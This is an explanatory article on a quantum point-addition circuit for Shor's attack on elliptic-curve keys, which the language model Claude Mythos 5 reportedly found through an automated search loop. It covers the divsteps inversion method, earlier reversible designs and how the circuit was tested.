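# Claude Mythos 5's elliptic-curve quantum circuit with about 17 times fewer Toffoli gates

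## What would a quantum computer have to compute to break elliptic-curve cryptography?

Elliptic-curve cryptography is a family of public-key methods that are secure because it is hard to recover a secret multiplier from two points on a curve. Secure web connections, encrypted messaging, electronic passports, software updates and most cryptocurrencies depend on it. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor devised an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer recover the multiplier, and researchers have since been working out how large that computer would have to be. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny et al., October 2026) presents a circuit for point addition, the step that uses most of the attack's computing resources. Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic, found the circuit. It has about 17 times fewer Toffoli gates,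 the most resource-intensive operations involved, than the low-qubit design used for comparison.

### Keys on a curve

For this purpose, an elliptic curve is the set of solutions (x, y) to an equation such as y² = x³ + 3, in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed prime the way hours wrap around at twelve. If the prime is 7, that equation has twelve solutions, and an extra point that serves as zero brings the total to thirteen. Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures use a curve called secp256k1, with the equation y² = x³ + 7. Its prime is 256 bits long, so the curve has close to 2²⁵⁶ points, a 78-digit number.

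Point addition combines two points of a curve into a third. Adding k copies of a point P gives a point written [k]P. To make a key pair, a user picks a random whole number k as the private key and publishes Q = [k]P as the public key (Litinski, 2023, *How to compute a 256-bit elliptic curve private key*). Everyone uses the same starting point P. On the thirteen-point curve, if P = (1, 2) and k = 9, the public key is (4, 2).

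Computing Q from k is fast even when k has 256 bits, because doubling P gives [2]P, doubling again gives [4]P, and a few hundred doublings and additions reach any multiple. Finding k from Q is harder. With thirteen points one can try every k, but on a large curve the standard method for ordinary computers, Pollard's rho, takes a number of operations close to the square root of the number of points. ECDLP LIVE's *Hall of Fame*, a ranking of attempts on test curves, puts that at 2¹²⁸ operations for secp256k1. That is about nine billion billion times the roughly 2⁶⁵ operations needed for a 131-bit curve from a 1997 challenge by the company Certicom, which the ranking still lists as unsolved.

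This is an unproven statement about known methods, and it came into some doubt in late 2026. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, described a preprint by researchers in Bochum, Germany, with an algorithm for ordinary computers whose running time on elliptic curves grows subexponentially, meaning more slowly than that of Pollard's rho. A further paper, of 24 November, led 菅野 to ask, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, whether ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature scheme, had really been broken. A growth rate describes what happens as keys get ever longer, and does not by itself give the work needed to break a 256-bit key. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat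 to the public. By then Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, had already asked how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true. Shor's algorithm is separate from these developments. It has been known for three decades that it would break elliptic-curve cryptography on a large enough quantum computer, but how large the machine must be is still an open question.

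### Shor's algorithm in outline

Quantum computers store information in qubits. Unlike a bit, a qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1, and a row of qubits (a register) can be in a superposition of every number that fits in it. One calculation then acts on all those numbers together, but measuring the register gives only one of them, at random. A quantum algorithm is therefore useful only if it makes the wanted answer likely to be measured.

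Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, lays out how Shor's algorithm does this for a public key Q = [k]P:

1. Put two registers, u and v, into a superposition of all their possible values.
2. Compute the point [u]P + [v]Q for all of those values at once.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which turns a regular pattern in the superposition into sharp peaks, to u and v.
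4. Measure u and v.

The pattern comes from the key k. Since Q is [k]P, the point in the second step equals [u + kv]P, which stays the same when u increases by k and v decreases by 1. With the toy key 9, the (u, v) pairs (0, 1) and (9, 0) both give the point (4, 2). The peaks encode that spacing, and ordinary arithmetic on a single measurement yields k more than half the time.

The second step takes nearly all the computation. Current designs split u and v into 16-bit pieces, look up the multiple of P or Q for each piece in a precomputed table, and add it to a running total. Two 256-bit registers make 32 pieces, and shortcuts at the start and end reduce the number of point additions to 28. The look-ups use about a tenth as many gates as the arithmetic, by Schrottenloher's estimate, and the Fourier transform adds very few. Reducing the gates in each point addition therefore reduces the total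 for the full attack almost in proportion. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a paper led by Google's quantum computing group, call point addition the algorithm's "primary bottleneck".

### Why adding points requires division

On a drawing of the curve, one adds two points by running a straight line through them, finding the third place where the line meets the curve, and reflecting that place in the horizontal axis. The line has a slope, and a slope is a fraction. For two different points (x, y) and (a, b), in the notation of Papa (2025), in *Validation of Quantum Elliptic Curve Point Addition Circuits*, the slope is

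λ = (y − b) / (x − a)

and the coordinates of the sum are

x′ = λ² − x − a and y′ = λ(a − x′) − b,

all in wrap-around arithmetic.

That arithmetic has no fractions, so dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse, the number that multiplies with it to give 1. Finding the inverse is called modular inversion. Modulo 7, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. Adding two points uses this kind of division. On the thirteen-point curve, [3]P is (2, 2) and [6]P is (5, 3). From [3]P to [6]P, y rises by 1 and x rises by 3, so the slope is 1 ÷ 3, which is 5 modulo 7. Then x′ = 25 − 2 − 5 = 18, or 4 modulo 7, and y′ = 5 × (2 − 4) − 2 = −12, or 2 modulo 7. The sum is (4, 2), which is [9]P, the public key from before.

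With a prime as small as 7, an inverse can be found by trial. For a 256-bit prime, programs use some version of Euclid's algorithm, which shrinks a pair of numbers step by step until only 1 is left and then works back. Finding the inverse of 3 modulo 7 takes one step. Since 7 = 2 × 3 + 1, it follows that 1 = 7 − 2 × 3, so the inverse is −2, which is the same as 5 modulo 7. Numbers of 256 bits take hundreds of small steps, and what each step does depends on the numbers the previous one left. The Mythos circuit uses a variant called divsteps, which repeats a simple step a fixed number of times.

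Inversion takes many more gates than multiplication. Papa rebuilt Litinski's 2023 circuit in software and counted the gates in each part for an n-bit prime. The ten multiplications take about 2.25n² Toffoli gates each and the four inversions about 26n² each, so inversion accounts for roughly four-fifths of the total of about 126n². The formula for the slope contains only one division, and the circuit uses the extra inversions to clear intermediate values. ECDSA-sized circuits of this older kind all have such extra steps. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026) also counts four modular divisions in one point addition, along with four multiplications and one squaring.

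### Reversibility and the cost of scratch work

A quantum computation must be reversible until measurement, meaning that the state before any step can be reconstructed from the state after it. Ordinary logic is not reversible. If the AND of two bits is 0, for example, the bits could have been 00, 01 or 10. A Toffoli gate computes AND reversibly by leaving the two input bits unchanged and flipping a third bit when both inputs are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND, and applying the gate again resets it to 0. Because each result needs its own qubit, a quantum circuit accumulates intermediate results that an ordinary program would overwrite.

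The circuit must also return every temporary qubit to its starting state, which is called uncomputation. The peaks in Shor's algorithm appear only if all the pairs (u, v) that lead to the same point leave the rest of the machine in exactly the same state. If an intermediate value that differs between those pairs is left behind, it stays entangled with the answer and the peaks disappear. The circuit usually resets a temporary qubit by reversing the steps that filled it, and the qubit can't be reused until then. 林 (2026), in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, compares the temporary values to the scratch work for a sum: keeping it takes up qubits, and clearing it takes more operations.

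The circuit needs four inversions because it has to clear its scratch work. It computes an inverse to get the slope and then uncomputes that inverse, which takes about as much work again. Once it has the new point, it must also clear the slope, and the only way to do that is to derive the slope again from the new coordinates. This requires another division with its own clean-up. Papa's simulations found four places in the published circuit where the clean-up failed for a few rare inputs, so helper qubits did not return to zero. The repairs added one qubit and 18n − 5 Toffoli gates, which is negligible next to 126n².

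Euclid's algorithm is particularly hard to make reversible because each step discards the information needed to undo it. Designers usually have the circuit record every choice it makes. In Schrottenloher's design, that record takes about 2.12n qubits, more than twice the length of the number being inverted. The circuit must keep the record alongside two other n-bit numbers while the second half of the calculation reads it back, so it takes up much of the memory used in a point addition.

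An ordinary program that halves even numbers and does something else with odd ones runs only the branch that applies. In a superposition, both cases are present at once, and reading the value to find out which applies would destroy the superposition. The circuit must therefore be one fixed sequence of gates that contains both branches, with control qubits determining which takes effect. As Gu and colleagues point out, every branch then adds gates, even one that matters only for some inputs. Likewise, a loop has to run long enough for the slowest input the designer wants to cover. Shor's algorithm still works if an occasional sum is wrong, so the circuit can omit some rare cases. Schrottenloher, for instance, leaves out the separate formula for adding a point to itself because that case almost never comes up.

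### Qubits against gates

The main resources such a circuit needs are logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Its peak qubit count is the largest number of logical qubits it holds at once, and its Toffoli count is the number of Toffoli gates it uses.

A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a single atom or a superconducting circuit, and it makes errors far too often for a calculation of millions of steps. A logical qubit spreads its information over many physical qubits so that the machine can detect and correct errors. In the surface code, the best-understood error-correction scheme, one logical qubit takes a few hundred to a few thousand physical ones, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. Newer codes need about ten or fewer, but they rely on connections between distant qubits that not all hardware offers. Existing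 machines have hundreds to thousands of physical qubits, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), so a circuit that needs a thousand logical qubits is well beyond them.

Researchers count Toffoli gates separately because they are harder to run on error-corrected quantum computers than simpler gates. Flipping a qubit, or flipping one qubit depending on another, is comparatively easy. A Toffoli gate uses up special quantum states that the computer must prepare separately, so the number of Toffoli gates largely determines the running time. The count is still only a proxy for running time. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), which reports on an open challenge to shrink point-addition circuits, notes that a score based on qubits and Toffoli gates ignores how many of the gates can run in parallel.

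Uncomputation, the clearing of intermediate results, creates a trade-off between the number of qubits and the number of gates. Suppose a calculation has four stages, each of which needs only the result of the stage before, and only the last result matters. One method computes all four results and then clears the first three in reverse order, which takes seven operations and room for four results. Another clears the first result as soon as the second exists, continues to the fourth, and clears the third. It then recomputes the first result to clear the second, and clears the first again. This takes nine operations but needs room for only three results. Inversion has hundreds of steps, so this choice comes up many times.

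For this reason, published designs for the full attack on a 256-bit key differ widely in the qubits and gates they need. Babbush and colleagues cite one that needs only about 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, while Litinski's needs roughly 200 million gates and more than twice as many logical qubits. The design with fewer logical qubits might not fit on a smaller machine, because its longer run requires stronger error correction, and so more physical qubits per logical qubit. Researchers judge a new circuit by where it falls relative to the trade-off frontier, the set of designs that no known design beats in both qubits and gates.

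## What was published in October 2026, and how did Claude Mythos 5 find the circuit?

The point-addition circuit came from a wider project on designing quantum circuits with language models. Gu and colleagues posted their preprint on 15 October 2026, and Anthropic published a post for general readers the next day. The team also put its circuits and the programs that test them in a public code repository called uncompute.

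The paper has four authors. Andi Gu, a physicist at Harvard, led the work as part of Anthropic's STEM Fellows Program, with Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic, as his mentor. They collaborated with Susanne Yelin of Harvard and Mikhail Lukin of Harvard and QuEra Computing, a company that builds quantum computers out of single atoms. QuEra's only connection to the paper is Lukin's affiliation. Nobody has run the circuit on QuEra's hardware or any other because existing machines are far too small for it, so the gate and qubit counts describe a design.

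The repository holds the written rules for each task, a reference function that gives the right answers, the candidate circuits, the test programs, and a computer-checked proof of some of the mathematics. 林, who went through it on 17 October, found a results file listing exactly 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and a peak of 935 logical qubits for the point-addition circuit. These counts cover a complete point addition on a 256-bit curve, including clearing the scratch work. Anyone who knows some Python can rerun the tests on an ordinary computer. Repeating the whole search would also take many calls to a language model.

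### Why a program can judge these circuits

Until recently, researchers designed circuits of this kind by hand and often spent months on a single subroutine, according to *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's quantum computing group that appeared a week after the preprint. Automating the work is hard because a program that proposes new circuits also needs a way to check whether they are correct.

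There is no practical way to do this for quantum circuits in general. An ordinary computer simulating a quantum computation has to store one number for every combination of bits the qubits could hold, so each extra qubit doubles the amount of storage needed. Forty qubits require about a trillion numbers, which Khattar and colleagues put at roughly the practical limit, and the Mythos circuit has 935 qubits. Most automatic optimizers avoid this problem by making only substitutions known to preserve the result, such as exchanging a short run of gates for an equivalent shorter one. Gu and colleagues point out that this keeps the optimizer close to its starting design. For example, it can improve an inversion circuit based on Euclid's algorithm, but it won't replace Euclid's algorithm with a different method.

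Arithmetic circuits are easier to check. A Toffoli gate turns one definite pattern of bits into another. For example, it changes 110 to 111 and leaves 100 as it is. If every gate in a circuit does this, or changes only the sign attached to a pattern, a definite input never becomes a superposition. A simulator can then track the state with one bit per qubit and a record of the sign, in time proportional to the number of gates. Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so a circuit that handles definite inputs correctly, including signs and scratch qubits, also handles superpositions of them correctly.

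The simulator that Khattar and colleagues released with their paper runs about 60 billion instructions a second on a single processor core, and it can check one large circuit on 102,400 inputs in two and a half minutes. The evaluator in uncompute relies on the same property. 林 explains that it tracks a set of bits and a sign for each sampled input and never stores a full quantum state.

With checks this fast, a language model can propose a design, find out what is wrong with it and try again many times a day. Others had used this approach on point addition before October. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues at Google released a simulator and test program for such circuits, and the organisers of the ECDSA.Fail challenge built a public competition on them. More than 100 people took part, most of them without a background in quantum computing, and their AI coding agents cut the Toffoli counts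 by about half. Gu and colleagues went further, because their search produced a different way to carry out the inversion.

### The search loop

For each task, the search ran as follows:

1. The researchers gave Claude a written specification in plain language.
2. Claude wrote a Python program that generates a circuit.
3. The evaluator ran the circuit on sampled inputs, compared the results with the right answers and counted the gates and qubits.
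4. The evaluator returned error messages and a score.
5. Claude revised the design or tried another one, and the search kept the most promising candidates for later rounds.

The model writes a program because a circuit with millions of gates is too long to write out one gate at a time. Most of those gates belong to repeating patterns, and a few lines of Python can generate a pattern hundreds of times. A program also makes large changes easy, since swapping one inversion method for another means rewriting one part of the program, even though every gate in the circuit may change.

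Gu and colleagues call the framework evolutionary. In a classic evolutionary algorithm, a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes random changes to the best ones and discards those that do worse. In this framework, a language model makes the changes, and it can read error messages, reason about why a design failed and use ideas from published work. The search followed several approaches at once, so that a promising but unfinished idea did not have to beat the best design immediately. It also used new sessions of the model, which began without the text of earlier attempts. Subagents, which are separate instances of the model, took on parts of the job.

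The evaluator was "independent" in that it was separate from the model, so Claude could not pass a circuit just by claiming that it worked. The research team still supplied the evaluator and set its rules.

The score was the Toffoli count multiplied by the peak qubit count, and lower was better. The point-addition circuit scores about 3.7 billion. Because the two counts are multiplied, cutting either one by a given percentage lowers the score by that percentage. A change that halves the number of gates but needs 50 percent more qubits lowers the score by a quarter, which is a reason to keep it. If the change doubles the number of qubits instead, the score stays the same. A search that minimized only the qubit count would have rejected both changes.

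That choice affects which circuits the search finds. Engineers whose machine has barely enough qubits would accept a much longer computation to save a few dozen of them, while engineers with qubits to spare would care mostly about running time. According to 林, the paper acknowledges that the right score depends on the hardware and the application. The combined cost is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows what the hardware will look like, but the best circuit by that measure may not be the best for a particular machine.

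### The 53-hour run

The elliptic-curve task took about 53 hours. According to *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами* (Antipov, 2026), people wrote the initial brief and occasionally asked Claude to consider a wider range of ideas, but did not step in during the ordinary rounds of proposing and testing.

The search ended up with divsteps, which Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang had published in 2019 for ordinary computers. In a reversible circuit, divsteps, like other relatives of Euclid's algorithm, needs many qubits to keep a full record of its choices. Claude's idea was to work out past choices from the numbers the circuit still holds, so that it would not have to store every choice.

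According to Antipov, the first rules for recovering a choice worked only on small examples. Claude then switched from trying out rules to analysing the mathematics. It derived new algebraic relations between the numbers before and after a step, and found a formula for recovering earlier steps. It tested the formula numerically, then wrote a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

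The evaluation loop let Claude quickly check whether a piece of algebra led to a circuit that needed fewer resources, counting those used to recover the choices. The evaluator's scores alone would not have been enough to find a rule that holds for numbers of any size, because a test can show that a rule fails on larger numbers but gives little help in finding one that works.

Anthropic describes Claude as "working largely on its own", which is a fair description of the 53-hour search. Before it began, people had chosen the task, written the specification, decided how to score the circuits and supplied the evaluator. The inversion method also came from published work. Antipov's headline compares the 53 hours with the years that scientists had struggled with the problem, but the two aren't directly comparable because Claude's search could draw on everything those scientists had published.

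The occasional requests to think more broadly may also have had more effect than one would expect from so few. Anthropic remarked that Claude tended to prefer familiar approaches. For reversible inversion, the familiar approach was some version of Euclid's algorithm with a stored record. Gu and colleagues describe divsteps as previously impractical for this purpose, so a model with that preference would have had little reason to start with them. One of the requests could have helped Claude to try divsteps, in which case a small human effort had a real effect on the central idea. Rerunning the search several times without such requests could test this.

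### The other seven tasks

The eight tasks come from numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory. Each is a building block that uses most of the resources in some larger quantum algorithm, as point addition does in Shor's. Gu and colleagues' examples of such building blocks include decoders for optimization, numerical functions for simulating physical systems, and circuits that load a table of ordinary data into a quantum computer. In seven of the tasks, Claude's circuits have significantly fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the best earlier ones.

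One of the seven is a decoder for a quantum optimization algorithm called decoded quantum interferometry, or DQI. The algorithm helps find a polynomial, a formula such as 3x² + x + 5, whose values land in as many as possible of a given list of allowed sets. DQI turns this into an error-correction problem and uses a decoder for Reed–Solomon codes, the codes that let a scratched compact disc play correctly. The decoder has to run reversibly inside the quantum computation.

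The earlier decoder circuit used the extended Euclidean algorithm, in which the order of operations depends on the input. Claude replaced it with the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, a decoding method that repeats the same steps a fixed number of times for any input. With some further changes, the Toffoli count fell from 5.1 million to 440,000. Antipov describes this as a roughly twelvefold reduction in the most resource-intensive part of the decoder.

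Claude then looked for ways to save memory. A circuit built for the worst possible input would need hundreds of qubits to hold many unusually large intermediate values. After 403 million simulations, Claude found that there is almost never more than one such value at a time, so the circuit reserves 19 qubits for it. About one run in 10,000 needs more room and fails, which the rules of the task allow.

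These two numbers have caused some confusion because Antipov's article mentions 403 million checks for the sake of 19 qubits directly below a headline about the resources needed to break cryptography. The article explains that both figures are for the optimization decoder and are unrelated to elliptic curves.

In both circuits, however, Claude replaced a form of Euclid's algorithm with a method that takes a fixed number of uniform steps, which suits a circuit that cannot skip branches. Both replacement methods were already in the literature. For the decoder, Claude mainly had to notice that a different textbook algorithm fitted the constraints better. For the elliptic-curve circuit, the known algorithm, divsteps, did not fit until Claude found a way to recover the choices made at earlier steps. The elliptic-curve result is therefore stronger evidence that the model can come up with something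 new, even though the decoder's improvement is also more than tenfold.

Khattar and colleagues at Google chose Reed–Solomon decoding for DQI as one of three problems in an open competition with a $150,000 prize pool. The other two are a circuit for inverse square roots, which simulations of fusion reactors need, and a set of look-up tables and rotations for quantum chemistry. In their own trials, AI coding agents had already significantly improved on the published circuits for these problems. It seems that many published designs could be improved a lot once a fast checker was available, and that other models could also have found some of Claude Mythos 5's other improvements.

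Anthropic concludes from the eight tasks that practical quantum computers "could arrive sooner than previously anticipated". Smaller circuits could speed this up because a smaller machine would be enough to do useful work, but they don't improve the hardware, which, as Antipov notes, still loses information to noise and needs better error correction and control electronics.

### Improvements in seven tasks or in eight

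In their abstract, Gu and colleagues report that Claude's circuits use fewer gates and fewer qubits than the best earlier designs in seven of the eight tasks. For the eighth, modular inversion, they report a new architecture that "substantially improves the Toffoli–qubit trade-off". In its post, Anthropic summarizes all eight together and writes that Claude found designs that "improve on the best published circuits", so readers could easily conclude that all eight use fewer gates and fewer qubits.

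The eighth task is the elliptic-curve one. Its name in the abstract refers to inversion, the most resource-intensive part of the calculation, but the published gate and qubit counts are for a whole point addition. Compared with the most compact earlier design, the new circuit has about 17 times fewer Toffoli gates but 12 percent more qubits (935 against 838).

Whether this counts as beating the best published circuit depends on which circuit it is compared with. 林 notes that the task's documentation gives no single baseline or factor of improvement because it lists several designs, some with fewer gates and more qubits and others with the reverse. The new circuit uses fewer gates and fewer qubits than some older designs. Litinski's 2023 circuit, for example, has roughly twice as many Toffoli gates by Papa's count, and the full attack built on it needs more than 2,000 logical qubits. The paper's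 count of seven is safer to repeat because it doesn't depend on choosing a convenient circuit to compare with the eighth.

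## What is new in the circuit's design?

The new part of the circuit is its method of modular inversion, which runs divsteps reversibly without storing every choice made along the way.

### Divsteps on an ordinary computer

Divsteps works on two whole numbers, f and g, and a small counter, c. To invert a number, a program sets f to the prime, g to the number and c to 1, and then repeats one step. If g is even, the step halves it and adds 1 to c. If g is odd and c is zero or negative, the step replaces g with (g + f)/2 and adds 1 to c. If g is odd and c is positive, the step replaces g with (g − f)/2, sets f to the old g, and replaces c with 1 − c. The halving never leaves a remainder, because f is always odd and the sum and difference of two odd numbers are even.

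For the inverse of 3 modulo 7, the example used earlier, the steps are:

| Step | Operation | Counter | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | swap, subtract, halve | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | halve | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | swap, subtract, halve | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | halve | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | swap, subtract, halve | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The program also tracks which multiple of 3 each number equals modulo 7. The final f is −1, which equals 2 × 3 modulo 7, so the inverse of 3 is −2, or 5 modulo 7.

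Once g is 0, further steps leave f and g unchanged. A program can therefore run the same number of steps for every input, provided that number is enough for the slowest one. Bernstein and Yang wanted this property for security, because if a program takes longer for some private keys than for others, an attacker who times it can learn something about the key. libsecp256k1, the code library that Bitcoin's main software uses for secp256k1 keys, bases its modular inversion on their 2019 paper.

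*ECDSA.Fail* points out that code that has to resist timing attacks and code for a quantum computer face similar constraints. In both, the sequence of operations can't depend openly on the data. Euclid's original algorithm doesn't suit these constraints because it divides one number by another at every step, and the length of each quotient depends on the input. According to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), a fixed circuit would have to make every step big enough for the longest possible quotient.

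For inversion, designers of quantum circuits have mostly used a relative of Euclid's algorithm that avoids long division. *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2017) uses Burton Kaliski's version, which needs only simple operations such as subtracting and halving. Its circuit repeats the algorithm's basic round 2n times for n-bit numbers. *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2020) explains that each round has four possible forms and that the circuit has to include all of them, each with its own control. It also considers several other approaches to inversion and finds the 2017 circuit the best starting point.

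Another advantage of divsteps is that it avoids comparing long numbers. Kaliski's algorithm has to find out which of two long numbers is larger, and a reversible circuit needs gates to compute each comparison and more gates to clear it. Divsteps checks only the last bit of g and the sign of the counter. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the ECDSA.Fail report, mentions the lack of full-length comparisons as a feature of the method, which it calls safegcd.

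### Why the circuit has to know its past choices

A reversible circuit must be able to run every step backwards, and the numbers left after a divstep may not be enough for that. After the first step in the table, f is 3, g is −2 and the counter is 0. The step started from f = 7 and g = 3 with the counter at 1, but f = 3 with the counter at −1 would have led to the same result if g had been either −4 or −7. To reverse the step, the circuit needs a record of which kind of step it took.

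Many recent point-addition circuits store every choice, in a scheme that Long and colleagues call record and replay. Such a circuit first shrinks the number to be inverted and records its choices. It then carries out the division by applying the same sequence of choices to a second number, and runs the first part backwards to clear the record. This saves space because the circuit no longer has to keep track of the long multiples in the worked example, but the record itself is still large.

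The leading circuits in the ECDSA.Fail competition use different methods to make the record smaller or easier to use. Jump-2 combines successive steps and packs the choices tightly, since only five combinations can occur in each step. Its record takes 609 of the circuit's 1,151 qubits. Ping-pong changes the algorithm so that each round leaves only one yes-or-no choice. It needs more rounds, and its record takes 704 of 1,321 qubits, but the arithmetic is simpler. In both circuits, more than half of the qubits hold the record at the busiest moment or are set aside for it.

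The problem is worse for divsteps. The original version of the algorithm has a proved limit of 741 steps for 256-bit numbers, compared with 512 rounds for Kaliski's. A straightforward record uses two qubits per step, one for whether g was odd and one for whether f and g changed places. That comes to 1,482 qubits, far more than the 935 in Claude's entire circuit. The record's length is probably a large part of why Gu and colleagues describe divsteps as previously impractical.

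### Recovering some choices and storing the rest

A circuit doesn't need to keep a record of a choice if it can recompute that choice from numbers it still has. For example, to double a number modulo 7, a circuit doubles it and subtracts 7 if the result is 7 or more, so 2 becomes 4, while 5 becomes 10 and then 3. The doubled number is always even, and subtracting 7 makes it odd, so the last bit of the answer shows whether the circuit subtracted. The circuit can use that bit to erase its record of the choice. Long and colleagues use this trick in one of their reference circuits.

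Claude's design applies the same principle to divsteps, where it is much harder to use. The last bit of one number is not enough to determine which choice was made, as the three possible histories of 3 and −2 show. Claude had to find algebraic relations between the numbers before and after a step that were strong enough to identify some of the earlier choices.

Working out a choice also takes gates. According to 林, who read the notes published with the code, the circuit recovers the choices that take few gates to work out and stores those that take more. Designers can vary how many choices the circuit stores. Storing more takes more qubits but fewer gates, so the design gives a family of circuits, one of which has 935 qubits.

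For a 256-bit prime, Schrottenloher's record takes about 543 qubits, and the two numbers held alongside it bring the total to about 1,055. Claude's circuit peaks at 935 qubits, too few for that arrangement, so its design must rely on recovering choices to save qubits.

*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026) argues that compressing a record saves at most 9 percent, and that compressing or recomputing it leaves the product of qubits and gates about the same. The paper estimates that methods that keep no record, including divsteps, need 1.3 to 4.4 times the resources per pass. Claude's circuit keeps part of the record, so these figures may not apply to it directly. They are consistent with the competition results, though, in which the best record-keeping circuits have more qubits than Claude's and fewer gates. Recovering choices seems mainly to save qubits, so it is most useful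 on a quantum computer that is short of them.

### From small cases to a proof

Antipov reports that Claude's first recovery rules worked on small examples, where a computer can try every input. For a prime near 100, there are fewer than 100 numbers to invert, so a rule can pass every possible test and still depend on a coincidence.

In *secp256k1 Point-Addition Challenge*, another competitor, foxhop, describes trying to shorten a different inversion method by running fewer rounds. With 18-bit registers, a limit of 15 rounds gave correct answers and a limit of 16 did not. With 32-bit registers, 16 worked and 15 failed, so testing only one size would have suggested the wrong limit for the other.

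If the rule for recovering past choices had come only from trial and error, anyone who wanted to use it for another prime or key length would have had to test it again. An algebraic relation that holds for numbers of any length avoids this problem. Claude's Lean proof covers the recovery of past choices and the largest number of steps an input can need, but not the complete circuit. Other researchers can use these results without trusting the search that produced them.

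The account of how Claude found the design comes from the team that ran the experiment and describes one successful search. It is believable, because a change from guessing patterns to deriving relations would explain why the work ended in a general proof. It is weaker evidence of how often Claude would find the same idea, which matters for judging the model but not for judging the circuit or the proof.

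### Earlier reversible versions of divsteps

Gu and colleagues write in their abstract that their architecture makes divsteps "viable" for reversible arithmetic, which leaves open that someone had already built a reversible version that was too large to be useful. Claude's circuit is not the first reversible divsteps circuit over a prime field (that is, for arithmetic modulo a prime), because there was an earlier one in the ECDSA.Fail competition.

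In September 2026, a month before the preprint, Long and colleagues described complete reversible circuits for division and multiplication that use divsteps for secp256k1 arithmetic. These circuits store both choices at every step, run for the full 741 steps, and need 3,300 qubits. They passed all 128 test cases in each direction, including some that take unusually many steps, as well as several thousand cases with small primes.

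Long and colleagues built this version for comparison with their ping-pong design and did not try to make it small. Ping-pong needs far fewer resources but has no comparable guarantee of finishing in time. The best limit they could prove for it is 197,376 rounds, while its circuits run for around 700. Nearly all random inputs finish within that many rounds, but inverting 3 would take 1,135. With divsteps, a designer can choose a number of steps that is certain to be enough, or choose a smaller number and accept a few failures.

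foxhop's notes, from the summer of 2026, may describe an even earlier attempt. They list two reversible inversion methods named after Bernstein and Yang, a "textbook" and a "refined" one, and give gate counts for the primes 5, 11 and 251. For the full-size circuit, foxhop used a record-and-replay method. The notes are weak evidence that either divsteps version worked properly. They describe at least one other circuit that passed the automatic comparison between two simulators even though it gave wrong answers, because both simulators agreed on the same wrong result. Still, they suggest that trying divsteps in a reversible circuit was an obvious enough idea for a competitor to have it independently.

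The central part of Claude's contribution is still new despite these precedents. The circuit by Long and colleagues makes divsteps reversible by storing its full history, which works for any computation given enough space. Claude worked out which parts of that history can be recovered from the numbers that remain. The general principle is not new. Point-addition circuits have long cleared the slope of the line by recomputing it from the coordinates of the new point, using an identity that Long and colleagues trace to a 2003 paper by John Proos and Christof Zalka. But finding relations that could clear the choices in divsteps was a separate mathematical problem, which neither the 2019 algorithm nor the September circuit had solved.

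Long and colleagues ended their paper with a list of open tasks, including an optimized reversible version of divsteps to compare with their own circuits. Claude's design, published a month later, is a smaller version of the kind they asked for.

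## How was the circuit checked, and what do the checks leave unproved?

No quantum computer can run the circuit, so the evidence that it works comes from ordinary computers. The team's evaluator tested the circuit on a large random sample of inputs, and a Lean proof covers part of the mathematics behind it.

### Testing one input at a time

Each gate in the circuit turns one definite pattern of bits into another or changes its sign, so an ordinary computer can follow a single input from start to finish. At the end of each run, according to 林, the evaluator checks three things:

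- **Output:** the coordinates of the new point are correct.
- **Phase:** the sign attached to the pattern of bits is correct.
- **Temporary qubits:** all of them are back at zero.

The phase check is necessary because a wrong sign changes no bits but can change what a quantum computer measures. For example, the smallest Fourier transform, which acts on one qubit, turns an equal superposition of 0 and 1 into a definite 0 if both parts have the same sign and a definite 1 if their signs are opposite. Shor's algorithm ends with much larger Fourier transforms, so a circuit that computed every point correctly but flipped the sign for many inputs could still ruin the result. This is a practical risk because designers often save gates by measuring a temporary qubit to clear it, which can leave a wrong sign that a later operation has to correct.

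One of the faults that Papa found in Litinski's circuit shows why the evaluator also has to check the temporary qubits. One temporary qubit marks when to use a precomputed slope, which the circuit needs for adding a point to itself. The circuit later clears the mark by checking whether the slope it used equals the precomputed one. In rare cases the slope of an ordinary addition happens to equal the precomputed one, and the qubit ends up at 1 when it should be 0. A test that looked only at the slope or the final coordinates could miss the mistake.

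Papa's tests used 12 points from a small textbook curve, where coincidences like this are common. On a 256-bit curve they are so rare that random tests would almost certainly miss them. Random testing at full size can therefore show that a circuit works on nearly all inputs, but not that it works on every input.

### What 100,000 samples establish

A 256-bit curve has about 10¹⁵⁴ pairs of points, far too many to test them all. For point addition, the evaluator tests the circuit on 100,000 sampled inputs and passes it if it fails on at most 20, or 0.02 percent. A run fails if it fails any of the three checks, even if it computes the correct point but leaves a temporary value behind.

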